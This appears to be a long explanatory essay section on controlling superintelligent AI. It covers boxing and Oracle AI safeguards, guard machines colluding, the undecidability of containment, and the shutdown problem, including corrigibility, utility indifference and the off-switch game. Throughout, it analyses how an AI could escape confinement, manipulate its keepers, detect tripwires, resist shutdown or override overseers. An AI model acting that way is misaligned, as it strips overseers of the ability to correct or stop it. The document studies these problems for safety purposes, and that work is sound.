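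Dividing the guards among several governments would avoid the monopoly but could make war more likely. In a passage archived by the Foresight Institute, Mark Gubrud argued that a standoff between roughly equal powers would be unstable if advanced AI fully automated arms production. Each side would feel pressure to start building up its forces first, and once large forces were in close contact, whichever side struck first would have the advantage.

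Moravec left control with voters, who would have to write laws for companies that understood those laws better than they did. The voters would be in a similar position to the makers of Good's machine, who could not tell good advice from bad, but the companies would also have a stake in what the laws said.

Bostrom asked in 1997 whether people could use one superintelligence to control another. The answer depends largely on whether the two would collude, which they could do even if they wanted different things. Suppose that the guard wants paperclips and the escaped machine wants postage stamps, and that while people are in charge, each gets 1 per cent of what the world's resources could provide. If the machines fight for everything with equal chances of winning, and the fight destroys a fifth of it, each can expect 40 per cent. If they divide the world peacefully, each gets 50 per cent. Both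 therefore do best by dividing it, which leaves people with nothing.

The figures are invented, and the machines would need some way to trust each other to keep the deal. A guard whose goal was to protect people would have no reason to accept it. But to build that guard, people would have to give at least one superintelligence the right goal, which is the problem the guards were meant to avoid. A guard much less capable than a superintelligence might be easier to trust, but also easier to deceive.

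Moravec's antitrust clauses also assume that somebody can count the companies. Bostrom asked how people would tell superintelligent minds apart if those minds could communicate, merge and divide at enormous speed. A law against collusion between companies would achieve little if they could merge and split again before anyone inspected them.

Drexler admitted that defence starts behind attack. A dangerous replicator would be far simpler to design than a system that could stop it, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. Building a shield would also take the same technology as building a replicator, so there would be a dangerous period when replicators were possible but shields were not ready. He relied on the leading force being far enough ahead to get through this period. If that force had automated engineers a million times faster than human ones and could use them for a year,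 it could base its shields on a million years' worth of engineering.

The same calculation favours an escaped superintelligence that is the fastest designer in the world. It would have the lead and could do a million years of engineering in each year it stayed free. People could try to compensate by running more guard machines, since the guards could use nearly all the world's computers and the escaped system could use only those it could reach unnoticed. Nobody knows how far greater numbers can make up for less ability. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a single game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each of their moves.

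The guards would therefore work best against a machine that was about as capable as they were and had escaped recently. They would also have to be in place before the escape, because anyone building them afterward would have to work in a hurry with whatever systems were left. Some of those systems might come from the same developer as the escaped machine and share its faults.

### Making people more intelligent

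Vinge hoped to narrow the gap by enhancing humans, which he called *intelligence amplification*. He thought this was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman ability than building a mind from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. In 1993 he thought a person with a PhD and a good computer could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. His suggestions included chess tournaments for human-computer teams and better tools for group work. He also considered wiring computers directly to the nervous system. A connection carrying even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke victims, and one to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second.

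Players later formed the chess teams he wanted, and for some years a good team of a person and a program could beat either a strong player or a strong program alone. As the programs improved, the human partner contributed very little. The same could happen in other kinds of work if computers keep improving and people don't.

Vinge had hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than building AI, but after looking back over his proposals, he was sure only that they might give people more options. One of his reviewers pointed out that enhancing individuals would create a rather sinister elite. Vinge added that humans had evolved to see competition as deadly, so a mind designed from scratch might turn out kinder than an enhanced human mind with its core of "fang and talon".

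Enhancing humans moves the control problem into people. An enhanced person who far outperforms everyone else in planning and social skill meets most of the definition of a superintelligence, and the rest of humanity would be no better able to stop him than to stop a machine. One advantage he has over a machine is that he starts out with human feelings and attachments that nobody had to program. But people with ordinary human motives have often abused great power over others, and the enhancement might also change his motives. Vinge himself wondered what fellow feeling a mind that had grown enormously could still have for the person it used to be.

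Kurzweil expected people to merge with their technology and gain near immortality. Joy doubted that whatever emerged would still be human. He put Kurzweil's scenario to the computer designer Danny Hillis, who answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis may well have been right, but the changes people get used to could include losing control.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil wrote that no purely technical strategy could work against advanced AI, because a greater intelligence will always find a way around measures devised by a lesser one. He recommended encouraging liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society, so that machines developed within it would reflect those values. He conceded that this was vague.

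Kurzweil's "always" is too strong. If someone encrypts a message with a random key that is as long as the message and never reuses it, no intelligence can read the message without the key. A safeguard can therefore hold against a superior mind if it rests on a limit of mathematics or physics. But somebody has to keep the key, and a superintelligence could try to manipulate that person. Kurzweil's claim is more reasonable as an expectation about safeguards that include people or complicated machinery. It also applies to his own remedy, social values, which would not restrain an escaped machine that had failed to absorb them.

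A merger also leaves open which part is in charge. If the machine part thinks a million times faster than the biological part, the biological part, like Vinge's keepers, cannot check the machine's advice in time. Bostrom asked whether people who sped themselves up enough to compete with superintelligences would still feel human, and whether it would matter if they did not.

Enhanced people could still be useful after an escape, because they would be harder to outwit than ordinary humans and less likely than a machine guard to strike a bargain that left humanity with nothing. But it would be difficult to have them ready in time. Vinge thought that the most powerful connections between brains and computers might have to be present while the brain was forming, and suggested starting with animal embryos. Even if that worked in humans, a child with such a connection would need some 20 years to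 grow up, so enhanced adults could help only if something else had held back the machine until then.

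## Machines that only answer questions, and the proof that containment is undecidable

Confinement was the obvious way to restrain a machine in the meantime. Until about 2009, people debated it mainly in essays, on mailing lists and through role-playing games. Philosophers and computer scientists then began to study it in academic papers, asking what a box would have to keep in and out, whether a machine that only answers questions would be safer than one that acts, and whether anyone could prove a machine harmless before releasing it.

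### Chalmers's leakproof world

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed creating AI inside a simulated world, where it could do as it liked without acting directly on ours. A blog report of one of his talks, *the leakproof singularity* (2009), lists his other conditions: the simulation should have no input from outside and no "red pills" (exits like the one in the film *The Matrix*), and the developers should go slowly.

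Chalmers was at least as worried about information getting into the simulated world as about things getting out. People could watch the simulated minds, but those minds must not find out how the watchers reacted, or they could learn to manipulate the watchers. In a paper the next year, he added that a superintelligence with access to human texts could work out much of our psychology. It could then behave in ways that made the watchers want to release it, without ever speaking to them. The simulated world itself would also contain clues about its designers, so he advised them to leave as few quirks in it as possible.

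Chalmers concluded that a perfectly leakproof simulated world was impossible, or at least pointless, because a machine is useful only if it affects people, and merely watching it lets information out. He thought a superintelligence that wanted to leave would almost certainly succeed. He still recommended simulated worlds for earlier and weaker systems, because their makers could study them for a while before giving them more access. If the makers disliked what they saw, they could leave the systems in isolation or slow the simulation down. He ruled out switching the simulation off if the systems were conscious, because that would be a form of genocide.

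Developers have since trained language models on human text, the opposite of what Chalmers advised. A box can still limit what such a model does, but it cannot withhold information about people that was already in the training text.

### Oracle AI

An *Oracle AI* is an AI built to act on the world only by answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, examined ways to control one and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, explains why the idea is attractive. Communists, libertarians and religious groups would want an AI that acts in the world to have very different values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately.

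That agreement covers less than it seems to, because a question about how to end a disease may have several accurate answers, some with terrible side effects, and choosing between them takes values. Yudkowsky had objected in *Dreams of Friendliness* that a powerful system that does not share people's values is frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions". Such a system might have a reason to escape, since more computers would help it find answers and control over its questioners would let it choose easier questions.

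The physical safeguards are the simplest. The keepers could put the oracle in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, give it no moving parts to control, surround it with explosives and bury everything in a concrete bunker. The companion paper recommends "dumb" precautions because a superintelligence might defeat an elaborate electronic lock, but without limbs it could not break through a wall. These measures would keep the oracle away from factories, where it would have many more ways to escape, but they would not stop it from persuading the people who read its answers.

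An oracle's keepers could limit its answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Each answer would carry at most about 1.6 bits of information, so the oracle would need roughly 10,000 answers to send as much information as a page of text. If they asked for probabilities to three significant figures instead, each answer would carry about 10 bits, and 1,600 answers would be enough. But even a one-bit answer can influence events if the question is important. For example, a government might ask which of two technologies to develop and follow the oracle's advice.

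Resetting the oracle after every question would prevent some long-term plans. Limiting the information it receives would probably achieve less, because a superintelligence could deduce a great deal from the questions themselves, and its keepers could not measure how much they were revealing.

The procedural safeguards are meant to catch a dishonest oracle. The keepers could ask only questions that people could answer themselves with enough time, and check a random sample of the answers. They should choose the sample after the oracle has answered, so that it cannot be honest only when it expects a check. If they check 1,000 answers and find no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of its answers are wrong. However, if the oracle gave 100,000 answers and lied in one, it would have a 99 per cent chance of passing. The method also excludes the questions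 that people could never answer unaided, which are a large part of the reason for wanting a superintelligence.

Another check is to tempt the oracle with something valuable that it is forbidden to take. According to the companion paper, this is useful during early development but nearly worthless later, because a superintelligence would recognise an obvious trap. The keepers could also put the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate. A lie would then work only if they all happened to tell the same one, which is unlikely if their designs and motives really differ.

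According to the companion paper, most further progress will probably come from work on the oracle's motivation. Even a rule against leaving the box would require the programmers to define the oracle in a way that covers copies, slightly altered copies, other programs that behave the same way, and groups of programs that do so together. Training an oracle with rewards is much easier than writing out its goals, but it is much harder to tell whether the training has worked.

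Armstrong later described an oracle that chooses each answer as if nobody would read it, so it would have no reason to pick an answer for its effect on the reader. Its answers would be less useful for some purposes. For example, if asked for next month's share prices, it would predict what they would be if nobody saw the prediction. The design also assumes that the programmers can give the machine exactly this goal.

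A goal of remaining an oracle, unlike the bunker or the resets, would still help after an accidental escape, for example if an operator copied the program to the wrong computer.

### Bostrom's classification

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divided control methods into capability control and motivation selection. The table follows the summaries in two posts from an online reading group, *Superintelligence 13* and *Superintelligence 14*, and adds a difficulty with each method.

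| Method | What people do | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability control** | | |
| Boxing | Minimise the machine's contact with the outside | It needs some contact to be useful |
| Incentives | Make cooperation the machine's best option | It may doubt that people will deliver the reward |
| Stunting | Limit its hardware, abilities or information | A machine weak enough to be safe may be useless |
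| Tripwires | Test it secretly and shut it down if it crosses a boundary | It may recognise the test |
| **Motivation selection** | | |
| Direct specification | Write rules or values into the program | People struggle both to decide what they value and to code it |
| Domesticity | Give it goals that cover only a small part of the world | Even a goal of making ten paperclips could justify endless recounting |
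| Indirect normativity | Give it a procedure for working out what to value | An error in the procedure affects everything it concludes |
| Augmentation | Start with a mind that has good motives and enhance it | Enhancement may change the motives |

Bostrom thought people should look for the best combination of methods rather than the best single one. For example, they could confine an oracle that also had no goal of escaping. According to a summary from IEET, a technology ethics institute, he held that people would have to put these methods in place before the machine became superintelligent, because it might be impossible to constrain afterwards.

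One reviewer, Brian Clegg, thought Bostrom paid too little attention to cutting the electricity, if necessary by shutting down the power station. The complaint is reasonable for a machine in one known building, but cutting the power helps much less once there are copies elsewhere. A different criticism, from the first of the reading-group posts, is that boxing, stunting and tripwires mostly buy time, because someone less careful may build an unconstrained machine while the careful developers keep theirs locked up.

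### The halting problem

Tripwires and tests can reveal that a machine is dangerous, but passing them does not prove that it is safe. Developers would prefer a program that could examine any other program and report whether it would ever harm anyone. Six researchers used a 1936 result by Alan Turing to prove that no such program can be right in every case.

Some programs eventually stop, which computer scientists call *halting*, and others run for ever. A program that adds two numbers halts, while one that keeps counting upwards from 1 does not. Other cases are much harder to judge, such as the earlier example of a program that searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes. Running a program does not always settle the question, because one that is still going after a year might stop the next day or never. The *halting problem* is to write a single program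 that correctly determines, for every program and every input, whether that program will halt.

Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether that program will halt. Suppose that such a predictor existed. A programmer could use it to build another program, called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses the predictor to check whether that program would halt if given its own text as input. Contrary then does the opposite, running for ever if the predictor predicts that the program halts, and halting if it predicts that the program runs for ever.

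Contrary can take its own text as input. It then runs for ever if the predictor predicts that it will halt, and halts if the predictor predicts that it will run for ever. The predictor is wrong either way, so a predictor that is always right cannot exist. Mathematicians call a yes-or-no problem *undecidable* if no program can answer every case correctly in a finite time.

### From halting to harm

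In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this result to AI. They imagined a checker that takes a program and its input and always reports correctly whether running them would harm humans. A second program would then block everything the checker flagged as harmful and allow everything else.

The proof that the checker cannot exist uses a program with two steps. The program first runs any computation you choose, in isolation so that this step cannot hurt anyone. If that computation finishes, the program then does something harmful. Otherwise, it never reaches the second step and is harmless.

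The program is therefore harmful if and only if the chosen computation halts. Any computation can be put in the first step, so a perfect checker for harm could solve the halting problem. Since no program can do that, a perfect checker is impossible.

For example, suppose the program first searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. The checker can call the program harmless only if no such number exists, so a correct verdict would also settle a question that mathematicians first asked in 1742. A checker might get this case right, but the proof shows that it cannot get every case right.

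The same construction works for many properties besides harm. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) includes the standard proof of Rice's theorem, which was published in 1953. In the proof, a program again runs an arbitrary computation first and shows a given behaviour only if that computation halts. The theorem covers every property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that people might not even be able to tell when a superintelligence had arrived, because "displays superintelligence" is such a property. Again, this rules out a test that works on every program, but people could still recognise a particular superintelligent machine from what it did.

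Rice's theorem does not apply to how a program is written. For example, a checker can always tell whether a program contains a certain instruction, because it only needs to read the text. Designers can therefore get guarantees by accepting only programs written in a form that is easy to check.

### What follows and what does not

The proof rules out a checker that always finishes and is right about every program with every input. It applies whether or not the checked program is intelligent, so it covers programs written by students too. People run billions of programs every day without a formal guarantee that they are safe.

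The first version of the paper described containing a superintelligence as "in principle, impossible". In the journal version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) narrowed the claim to "total containment". They also stated explicitly that people can predict whether some programs will halt, and added a passage on approximate solutions. They conceded that computability theory cannot establish whether the practical confidence people have in ordinary software would be justified for a superintelligence.

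Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment is very demanding because it requires a control strategy that stops the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". Without the second requirement, containment is easy in theory, since a checker that rejects every program never lets a harmful one through. A somewhat more useful checker looks for a proof that a program is safe and rejects the program if it finds none within a fixed time. Alfonseca and colleagues are correct that the best people can hope for is an arbitrarily small but positive error rate, but if this checker's proofs are sound and its model of harm is right, all its errors are rejections of harmless programs.

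Alfonseca and colleagues also argued that a checker would have to simulate the program it was checking, but this is true only of some programs. If a program has no loops or jumps, for example, a checker can tell without running it that it will reach its last line.

Their argument for applying the theorem to a superintelligence is also weaker than the theorem itself. They assumed that a superintelligence could simulate any computation and that at least one of its possible operations would harm people. But the harmful operation might not depend on the result of the simulation. For example, a machine could run any computation its users supplied and switch on a green light when it finished. An engineer could inspect the wiring to verify that the machine wasn't connected to anything dangerous, without being able to predict when the light would come on.

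Real computers also have limited memory. A computer that receives no new input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever. A checker could therefore settle every case in principle, but this is hopeless in practice because even a kilobyte of memory has more than 10^2,466 possible states. A deadline also makes the problem decidable, since you can find out whether a program will halt within a million steps by running it for a million steps. For real machines, the obstacles are the amount of calculation, the need for an accurate model of the world and the difficulty of defining harm, a definition the proof assumes already exists.

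Small programs can still be extremely hard to predict. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated this with *busy beavers*, the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before halting. The best one then known with five internal states wrote 4,098 symbols and took 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other five-state programs were unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that no five-state program does better, which settled this case after decades of work even though the busy beaver problem is undecidable in general. A superintelligence would be vastly larger than a five-state program, but its makers could design it to be easier to analyse, which nobody had done for the busy beavers.

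### The cost of caution

A checker that rejects everything it can't prove safe will reject many harmless programs. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) discusses this problem for today's software agents, with the example of an agent that must stay within a refund limit. Ideally, a checker would have three qualities:

- it never approves a program that could exceed the limit;
- it approves every program that stays within it;
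- it always finishes.

Rice's theorem means that no checker for arbitrary programs can always finish, reject every unsafe program, and approve every safe one. For a dangerous machine, it is sensible to give up the last of these and accept that the checker will reject some safe programs.

Designers can also restrict a program's actions instead of analysing the program. If the payment service refuses any single refund above £50, no program can make one, whatever its code does. The agent could still issue a hundred refunds of £49, so the service also needs to keep a running total. This works well when the service can measure what it is supposed to limit, but no service can measure harm to humans in the same way, particularly harm from advice that seems good when people receive it.

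Programmers already accept some restrictions in exchange for guarantees. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026), although mainly about physics, gives the example of type systems, which limit how programmers may combine different kinds of data. These limits let the compiler, which translates the program into a form the computer can run, rule out certain errors before the program starts. The compiler also rejects some programs that would have worked. Having to rewrite them is usually a minor inconvenience, because there is nearly always another way to write the same program.

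Requiring a proof of safety might severely limit what a superintelligence could do. Alfonseca and colleagues noted that people use formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, for restricted tasks such as train scheduling. They thought it useless for a superintelligence, which would need broad abilities and information about the whole world to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. This prediction about engineering does not follow from their theorem, but it is plausible. If only a much weaker machine could pass verification, Vinge's objection would apply, because competitors would be tempted to run a stronger machine that had not passed.

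A more intelligent checker could certify more safe programs, because it could find proofs that people or simpler programs miss, but it could never certify all of them. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) considers an imaginary device called a halting oracle, unrelated to an Oracle AI, that correctly answers whether any ordinary program halts. Even a machine equipped with this device could not solve the halting problem for other machines equipped with it, and an ordinary superintelligence would not have such a device. If the checker's developers found a safe program that its rules had missed, they could add that program to an approved list, but the longer set of rules would still miss others.

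The recent papers accept the mathematics and disagree mainly about what to do with it. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) proposes teaching students to recognise claims that Rice's theorem rules out, because companies often treat verifying AI behaviour as a matter of enough effort. This would help students judge companies' claims. No company can check every program perfectly, but one may still have proved a single property of a single program.

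Such a proof could remain valid after an escape, unlike a tripwire or a locked room. It would have to hold for every input the machine might receive, because the designers could no longer control what the machine read. It would also have to cover any new programs the machine wrote, including replacements for itself. The machine could not rely on its makers to check those programs, so it would have to check them itself and reject any it could not prove safe. That would slow its self-improvement, and Chalmers thought it optimistic to expect the first superhuman machines to come from such a heavily constrained method.

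### Yampolskiy on uncontrollability

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, advised in 2012 that people should never let an AI out of its box. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argued much more broadly that people cannot fully control advanced AI by any method. He wrote that the best they can hope for is safer AI, and that this is not enough when human survival is at stake.

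He began by pointing out that nobody had proved the control problem to be solvable, even in principle, and he was right that researchers had been assuming it was. But the lack of such a proof doesn't show that the problem is unsolvable, and he acknowledged that nobody knew its status "with any degree of confidence". He quoted Yudkowsky's distinction between a mathematical proof of impossibility and "I can't see any way to do that", and said he was aiming for a proof.

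The undecidability proof cannot establish Yampolskiy's conclusion. It rules out only a checker that is right about every program, whereas he needs to rule out every way of controlling a machine. One way would be to design the machine and the proof of its safety together, as engineers do for some critical software. Nobody knows how to do this for a superintelligence, but that makes it impossible only in the second, weaker sense.

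Yampolskiy concentrated on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he reasoned that anyone who could solve this problem could also solve the easier ones. That is sensible for someone looking for a solution, but failing at the hardest problem doesn't mean that the easier ones are hopeless. He accepted that people can fully verify a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe, and left the cases in between for later work. Those cases matter a great deal, because people may be able to use machines of intermediate ability to prepare for stronger ones. Yampolskiy replied that technology will eventually force people to face the worst case, and that they will get only one chance at it.

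He also argued that exact obedience would be a poor kind of control, because orders can be ambiguous, contradictory or paradoxical. No machine can obey the order "disobey this order", for example. But operators only need a machine that reliably follows a few important orders, such as an order to stop, and a paradox about other orders does not show that this is impossible.

His conclusion therefore depends heavily on requiring complete safety. Nobody can guarantee that a bridge will never collapse, but people still say that engineers know how to build safe bridges. Yampolskiy anticipated this objection, writing that for risks to human existence, "there is no such thing as partial safety", but this is too strong. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, people have about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a century. Better controls that cut the risk to 0.01 per cent a year would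 raise that to 99 per cent. The smaller risk would still add up to even odds of catastrophe after about 7,000 years, so it is not the same as safety, but people would have much longer to reduce it further.

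## Off switches and machines that accept being switched off

An order to stop would be worth having even if it were the only order a superintelligence obeyed. Turing suggested turning off the power, but did not account for a machine that could interfere with the switch. Since about 2010, researchers have tried to work out what goals would lead a machine to leave the switch alone.

### Why a machine would avoid shutdown

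Stuart Russell summarizes Omohundro's argument about shutdown as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot whose only goal is to deliver coffee might expect someone to switch it off on one trip in ten. If it disables the switch first, it can deliver the coffee every time instead of nine times in ten. Disabling the switch is therefore worthwhile if the robot gives up less than a tenth of a delivery to do it.

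*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses Alexander Turner and colleagues' mathematical version of the argument. In it, an agent's first move either takes it into one of two rooms or shuts it down for good. Shutdown rules out every later option, while each room leaves several open, so for most goals the best move is to enter a room.

But developers do not pick a machine's goals at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a machine may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and that staying on could help with some and hurt others. The catastrophe that a shutdown was meant to prevent would also harm many goals. He concludes that the argument needs further assumptions about which goals the machine has and how strong they are. He is right, but people would still need a way to make sure that a machine had safe goals.

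### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility* is the property of accepting correction and shutdown without resisting, deceiving or manipulating the operators. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set four conditions for it:

1. The machine tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least tells the programmers.
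4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even when it modifies itself or builds new systems.

One way to get this behaviour is to keep the machine's existing goals and add penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button. Soares and colleagues thought this unsatisfactory because the machine would still gain from keeping people away from the button and would look for ways to do so that the penalties did not cover. They compared it to stopping a toaster from burning bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

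They then studied a machine with a single shutdown button. When someone presses the button, the machine should shut down, and so should anything it has built. The machine should have no reason to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise do its work well. It is difficult to choose how much the machine should value a shutdown. In the table below, normal work earns the machine 100 points, interfering with the button loses it 10 points, and there is an even chance that the operators will press the button.

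| Value of shutting down after a press | Leave the button alone | Prevent the press | Cause the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | **60** | 90 | 10 |
| 100 | **100** | 90 | 90 |
| 300 | **200** | 90 | 290 |

The machine leaves the shutdown button alone only when shutdown is worth 100 points. If shutdown is worth 20 points, the machine stops the button from being pressed, and if it is worth 300, the machine gets it pressed. A machine that would gain many points from shutdown but could not reach its own button might do harm so that people would press it.

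### Utility indifference

Setting the value of shutdown at 100 works only while normal work is also worth 100, and the machine's prospects may change from moment to moment. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a correction that keeps the two values equal. He imagined an AI watched by a person with a finger on a detonator. If the AI decided to defect, it would first have to take control of the explosives or the person. But if it valued an explosion exactly as much as a successful defection, it would have no reason to take control of either.

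The correction is

adjusted value of shutdown = ordinary value of shutdown + (expected value if nobody presses the button − expected value if somebody does).

If shutdown is ordinarily worth 20 points to the machine and normal work is worth 100, the correction adds 80 points to shutdown. If the work later becomes worth 500 points, the correction rises to 480, so the two outcomes are still worth the same and the machine gains nothing by favoring either.

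*Stopping Superintelligence*, an undated essay by Tyler, expected an adjustment of this kind to remove most of a machine's resistance to shutdown. Soares and colleagues proved that a machine with their version of the correction shuts down when it sees the button pressed, and that it will not accept even a tiny loss to change the chance of that happening. But they also proved that, until someone presses the button, the machine behaves exactly as if nobody ever will.

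Such a machine has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy building machinery, and software that ignores the stop signal takes one minute less to write. It will write the software that ignores the signal, however much damage the machinery might do after someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues say Armstrong's own version avoids this fault but still makes the machine act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

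The machine may also press the button itself to avoid bad news. In an example from Soares and colleagues, it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Its expected score is 5 points if it just watches, but 10 if it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. This is because it counts only the cases where the button stays unpressed, and in all of those the coin lands heads. By the same logic, the machine would have a reason to change people who tended to press the button after something it considered very good news.

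*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows more generally that no machine that maximizes a single running score can meet all of Soares and colleagues' requirements throughout a certain class of environments. In these environments, the machine can, among other things, permanently replace its own reward with a higher one. The result does not cover machines that keep several scores separate.

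Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defends building an AI that wants to be shut down. If such an AI learned to escape and gained access to its own off switch, it would shut itself down instead of attacking. People would have to keep the switch out of its reach to get any work from it, and the AI might then manipulate or threaten them into pressing it. Goldstein considers this objection less serious than it looks. It seems most serious for a superintelligence, which could do a great deal of harm while it waited to be shut down.

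### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) tries to give the machine a positive reason to keep its off switch working. In the game, a robot tries to do what a human wants but is not sure what that is. The human knows, but cannot write it down completely. The robot can take an action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches the robot off.

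Say the robot thinks that the action has an 80 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. Its options are then worth:

- acting without asking: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4;
- switching itself off: 0;
- deferring to a perfect judge: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Deferring is best because the human stops the action only when it is bad. Her decision gives the robot information, which a random power cut would not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot with this aim never loses by deferring to a rational human. It strictly gains if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

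Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, she allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*.

This is more than 4 only while *e* is below one third. If she errs more often than that, the robot serves her better by ignoring her. As an example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues said that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human errors and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

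The human's margin for error shrinks as the robot becomes more certain:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting without asking | Deferring to a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which deferring still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that was 99 per cent sure it was right would override even an excellent overseer who is right 97 times in 100. A superintelligence would probably be very sure about most things, including what people want, so it would often have little reason to defer. Yudkowsky had expected the same of his own design. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also noted that a robot that can learn what the human wants in some other way may have a reason to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

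This can be harmful when the robot is confident and wrong, which is when people most need an off switch. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) showed that if programmers make a mistake in the reward function, machines of this kind can violate each of Soares and colleagues' conditions on the shutdown button. It concluded that, without extreme precision and foresight, the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

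Designers could make the robot less certain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it more willing to defer but less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a machine may bypass even a perfectly rational human whose interests it fully shares. In the paper's example, a woman wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code for deleting them is old or new. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

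| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The average result is 1. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. She then knows from a request that the code is new, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the average rises to 1.75. When she has version 1.0 and the code is old, the assistant runs code she would have refused, and she is better off.

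If the machine could tell the human everything it had observed, it could always defer to her without making the result worse. But smaller improvements can make the machine defer less. Garber and colleagues constructed cases where this happens after the human learns more, or after the machine becomes able to send one extra message. If the machine already knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer.

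A superintelligence might be unable to explain what it knows in a way people could follow. Confinement makes this worse, because an oracle that can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" cannot give its keepers the information they would need for deferring to them to be worthwhile. A wider channel would help only if the machine shared their goals, as it does in the game. Otherwise, the machine could use the channel to manipulate them.

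### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) examined how general the difficulty is, using three theorems that also apply to machines that do not maximize a score. The theorems assume, for example, that the machine's preferences are consistent and, in one theorem, that it thinks at least one step ahead.

According to his First Theorem, a machine that would rather keep running will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and one that would rather shut down will try to get it pressed. The theorem assumes that the machine does not mind the act of interfering with the button.

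The Second Theorem suggests that a useful machine will usually have a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed. Thornley gives the example of a machine that can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, which makes 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run. If the machine always prefers more facts when comparing runs of the same length, it can be neutral in at most 6 of those pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to interfere with the button.

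According to the Third Theorem, a patient machine will make sacrifices to control its shutdown button. If a fact-finding machine would rather discover 101 facts later than 50 now, it may give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown and discover the 101. More patient machines are generally more useful, but they will also sacrifice more to control the button.

Thorstad objects that the First Theorem leaves out the effect of a request to shut down. His dog would rather keep what it has picked up, but drops it when he tells it to. A machine that cared about people's wishes might likewise prefer to keep running only until someone asked it to stop. The request would also be evidence that something might be going badly wrong. This is a fair objection to treating the theorem as a prediction about every machine, but it assumes that the designers have already made the machine care about people's wishes.

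Developers could try to train a machine to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts this could give people real assurance. The machine might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference it encountered in training, or its dislike might be too weak to resist an unusually good opportunity.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of the kind of game Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied. Non-Archimedean utilities include values that no amount of something else can outweigh. Giving shutdown that status would deal with the weakness Thornley describes, but Soares and colleagues had warned against requiring a machine to preserve its shutdown behaviour at all costs, because it might spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

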